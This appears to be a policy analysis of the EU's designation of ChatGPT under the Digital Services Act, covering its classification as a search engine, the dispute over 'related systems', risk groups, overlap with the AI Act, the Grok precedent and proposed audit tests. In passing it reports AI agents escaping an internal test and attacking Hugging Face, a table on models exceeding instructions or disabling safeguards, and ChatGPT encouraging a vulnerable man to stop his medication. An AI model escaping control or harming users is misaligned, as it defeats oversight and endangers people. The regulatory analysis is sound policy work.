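OpenAI's first risk assessment is due then, but the public will probably wait much longer to read it, because OpenAI does not have to publish it until after the audit. The first 19 services published theirs 15 months after their duties began. On that timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's first assessment and audit around April 2028.

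### Why the Commission chose "search engine"

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service that responds to prompts partly by searching the web. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had argued for much the same reading six months earlier, noting that ChatGPT finds and links to live websites, that users can make it their browser's default search engine, and that recital 119 of the AI Act already describes chatbots that work this way.

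The main objection to applying the DSA to ChatGPT is that the law regulates intermediaries, which carry or store other people's material. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the law's three kinds of intermediary. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University raises a similar doubt because a chatbot generates most of its output itself.

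The Commission's reading is easy to defend when ChatGPT summarises pages it has just found, because the definition does not restrict the format of results. It is harder to defend when ChatGPT answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse compare the knowledge stored in a model to a search engine's index, but unlike that knowledge, an index leads users to pages they can check.

They also consider ChatGPT partly a platform, because paying users can publish customised versions of it (custom GPTs) for others to use. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that platforms enjoy "safe harbour", a protection from liability for what their users post. Calling ChatGPT a platform therefore had a drawback for the Commission, because it could have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content.

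### The dispute over "related systems"

Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". If ChatGPT's designated service is web search, it is unclear whether the rest of the chatbot is a related system that OpenAI must assess too.

OpenAI told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", which suggests a narrow reading but doesn't fully commit the company to it. Stan cites a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations uncovered. On that reading, the DSA covers a request for the names of local election candidates, but perhaps not a discussion of whom to vote for.

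Earlier designations give the narrow reading some support. The Commission designated WhatsApp for its public broadcasting feature, Channels, and designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its private messages.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for the wider reading, that the designation covers more than ChatGPT's search function. The Commission's announcement names "ChatGPT" as a whole, whereas Ofcom's British register lists only search. The Commission also said it may now examine "any related system" where applicable. Bassini considers the matter open.

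The wider reading is more persuasive for ChatGPT than for WhatsApp, where a private message never passes through Channels. In ChatGPT, the same model determines whether to search, reads the pages, writes the answer and carries on the conversation. Suppose a user asks which parties are standing in an election, and ChatGPT searches the web. She then asks which one suits her, and it answers without searching again. On the narrow reading, OpenAI's duty to assess would cover the first answer but not the second, and the model under assessment would determine where the duty stopped. OpenAI could also narrow the duty by training the model to search less often.

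A compromise would cover the chat function wherever it shapes a search answer or follows from one. This would include the second message above but exclude a conversation that never involves the web.

### What an assessment would cover in each risk group

The DSA's first group of risks concerns illegal content. ChatGPT can link to illegal material, and it can also generate it, such as hate speech that a user requests as satire. OpenAI could object that the law concerns the "dissemination" of illegal content, while ChatGPT shows each answer to one person. Hacker and colleagues also read the law as requiring some element of spread. The objection is reasonable for a single unusual answer, but much weaker if thousands of people can get the same instructions for fraud. OpenAI's assessment should therefore estimate how often illegal answers and links occur in ordinary use, and how often jailbreaks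 succeed.

Fundamental rights cover a wider range of problems. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. Hacker and colleagues would not count such a case as systemic if it were rare, so OpenAI needs to know how often its model invents damaging claims about real people. OpenAI would also have to count refusals of lawful questions and test for discrimination, for example by changing only the name in a request for career advice.

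The same group includes media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine want the assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Lorente and Gardhouse cite figures showing that ChatGPT sent readers to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. But they also cite research finding that Google users were about half as likely to click a link when they saw an AI summary. Counting only clicks would leave out readers who got what they needed from the summary and never visited the publisher.

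For elections and civic discourse, OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's answers about voting rules with official information in every EU country. A subtler risk is that people who receive one fluent answer stop comparing sources. Lorente and Gardhouse take this risk seriously, but assessing it would require long studies of users, and a yearly assessment is unlikely to settle it. This group of risks also covers public security, including help with phishing or weapons.

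A narrow reading of the law would most weaken coverage of the last group of risks, which includes health, minors, well-being and gender-based violence. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation that found ChatGPT had reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his medication and take more ketamine. Such harm can build up over a long conversation without any web search. If the law covers the chat function, OpenAI would have to report how reliably ChatGPT recognises a crisis, and Bassini expects that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms.

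Advertising can add to the risk in any group. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, and they are chosen partly by the topic of the conversation. An assessment would have to consider, for example, which advertisements ChatGPT shows someone who has just said she hates her body.

### What OpenAI's safety framework covers and the DSA does not

OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up the development of better models. The table compares these risks, and the risk of losing control over a model, with what a DSA assessment could cover.

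| Risk | What a DSA assessment of ChatGPT could cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Dangerous answers to the public, as a threat to public security | What the model can do without filters; versions for vetted customers |
| Hacking | Help with phishing or malicious code | Attacks by agents that OpenAI runs internally or sells outside ChatGPT |
| AI self-improvement | Almost nothing | Models' work on OpenAI's own research |
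| Loss of control | An agent in ChatGPT that exceeds a user's instructions | A model that escapes or disables safeguards before release |

The gaps arise because the DSA's duty concerns a service and its effects in the EU. When OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, they were not serving any ChatGPT user, so even an excellent DSA assessment would not have covered them. Even if OpenAI's test systems counted as "related systems", the risk would still have to stem from the service.

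Both the framework and the DSA cover help with weapons. OpenAI can use the same jailbreak tests for both, but it needs a separate conclusion for each, because only the DSA conclusion assumes the safeguards are in place. A finding of "above the threshold" under the framework therefore cannot replace a DSA finding such as "medium residual risk", or vice versa.

### Recital 118 and the risk of falling between two laws

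The AI Act tries to limit this overlap by presuming that a model built into a designated service meets the Act's risk duties by complying with the DSA's. Under recital 118, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, the presumption holds unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified".

OpenAI could reasonably rely on this presumption for dangerous answers inside ChatGPT, but not for self-improvement. The presumption applies only to the extent that a model is built into the designated service, and OpenAI also sells its models to other companies. Someone also has to identify an uncovered risk before the presumption stops applying, and OpenAI, which is best placed to do so, has the least reason to.

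A more serious gap could open if the DSA's duties apply only to search. Emotional dependence on ChatGPT, for example, arises in chat, so the DSA would not cover it. The AI Act might not cover it either, because its definition of systemic risk requires a risk specific to the most advanced models, and people can become attached to older chatbots too. Invented facts could fall into the same gap. Hacker and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to invent fewer of them, which makes it hard to call the problem specific to those models.

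*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, gives the DSA's audits more weight. It makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems that are, or are built into, designated services. But its recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment, safeguards and audit the "first point of entry" for examining such systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the Commission's DSA staff may ask the Office for its opinion.

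The same recital lets authorities use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose an auditor reports that ChatGPT's biology filter often fails in Polish, and OpenAI removes that passage from the public version. The Commission's DSA staff would still receive it. The AI Office, which is part of the same Commission, would need OpenAI's consent to use it or would have to obtain the evidence again with its own powers. The rule protects companies from being fined under one law for what they disclosed under the other, but it creates much of the double work the two laws were supposed to avoid.

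Hacker and colleagues propose a joint analysis that would also cover risks that arise only when a model and a platform are combined. OpenAI could start by keeping one file of test results and drawing separate conclusions from it for each law.

### Grok as the earlier case

The Commission had already begun to examine a generative model under a platform's duties when it opened its investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026. X was already a designated platform and Grok was one of its features, so the Commission did not have to decide whether a chatbot could be a search engine. A Commission source said in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network "as Grok is".

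Hacker and colleagues consider Grok a nearly perfect example of a combined risk, because the model can make fake sexual images and X can spread them. Testing the model alone would not show how the images spread. X's 2026 report mostly treated fake images as content made elsewhere, an approach that overlooks the images Grok makes.

ChatGPT has no public feed, so this part of the case applies to it only weakly. The duty to assess critical changes before launch, which is also at issue in the Grok investigation, matters more. A new model can alter almost every answer, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that replacing the model is a minor change. OpenAI already publishes a system card with each major model, but a card organised around dangerous abilities would need new sections on subjects such as elections and minors.

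### What the first audit could test

An auditor that declined to vouch for ChatGPT's algorithms, as the large accounting firms did for the platforms', would have little left to examine, since a model writes nearly everything the user reads. Useful tests would include the following:

- Search and memory: ask 400 factual questions about elections with web search on, and again with it off. If 4% of the answers are wrong with search and 12% without, the gap is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The narrow reading would then exempt the less accurate half of the product.
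- Sources: check whether the cited pages support the answers. ChatGPT's search uses material from OpenAI's commercial partners, so the auditor should also check whether it cites them more often than similar publishers.
- Long conversations: have test accounts, some registered to teenagers, show the same signs of a crisis in the second message and in the sixtieth, and compare the responses.
- Advertisements: record those shown to the test accounts and look for each one in the public repository, a check that would have exposed the gaps FTI missed at X.
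- Launches: list every change of model or major feature during the year, and ask for the assessment OpenAI made before each one.

Auditors need a criterion before they can test some duties. For the duty to offer recommendations without profiling, Bassini asks when a chatbot contains a recommender system. If ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian and suggests restaurants accordingly, the auditor has to decide whether the user is entitled to suggestions that don't use that information.

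The auditor will also need to decide which parts of ChatGPT the audit covers. If it accepts a definition from OpenAI that limits the service to web search, it should print that definition beside every verdict, because a reader who sees "positive" next to ChatGPT will assume the verdict covers conversations. OpenAI might also use that definition to withhold chat records as irrelevant. The auditor could still test the chat function from ordinary accounts and publish the results without a verdict.
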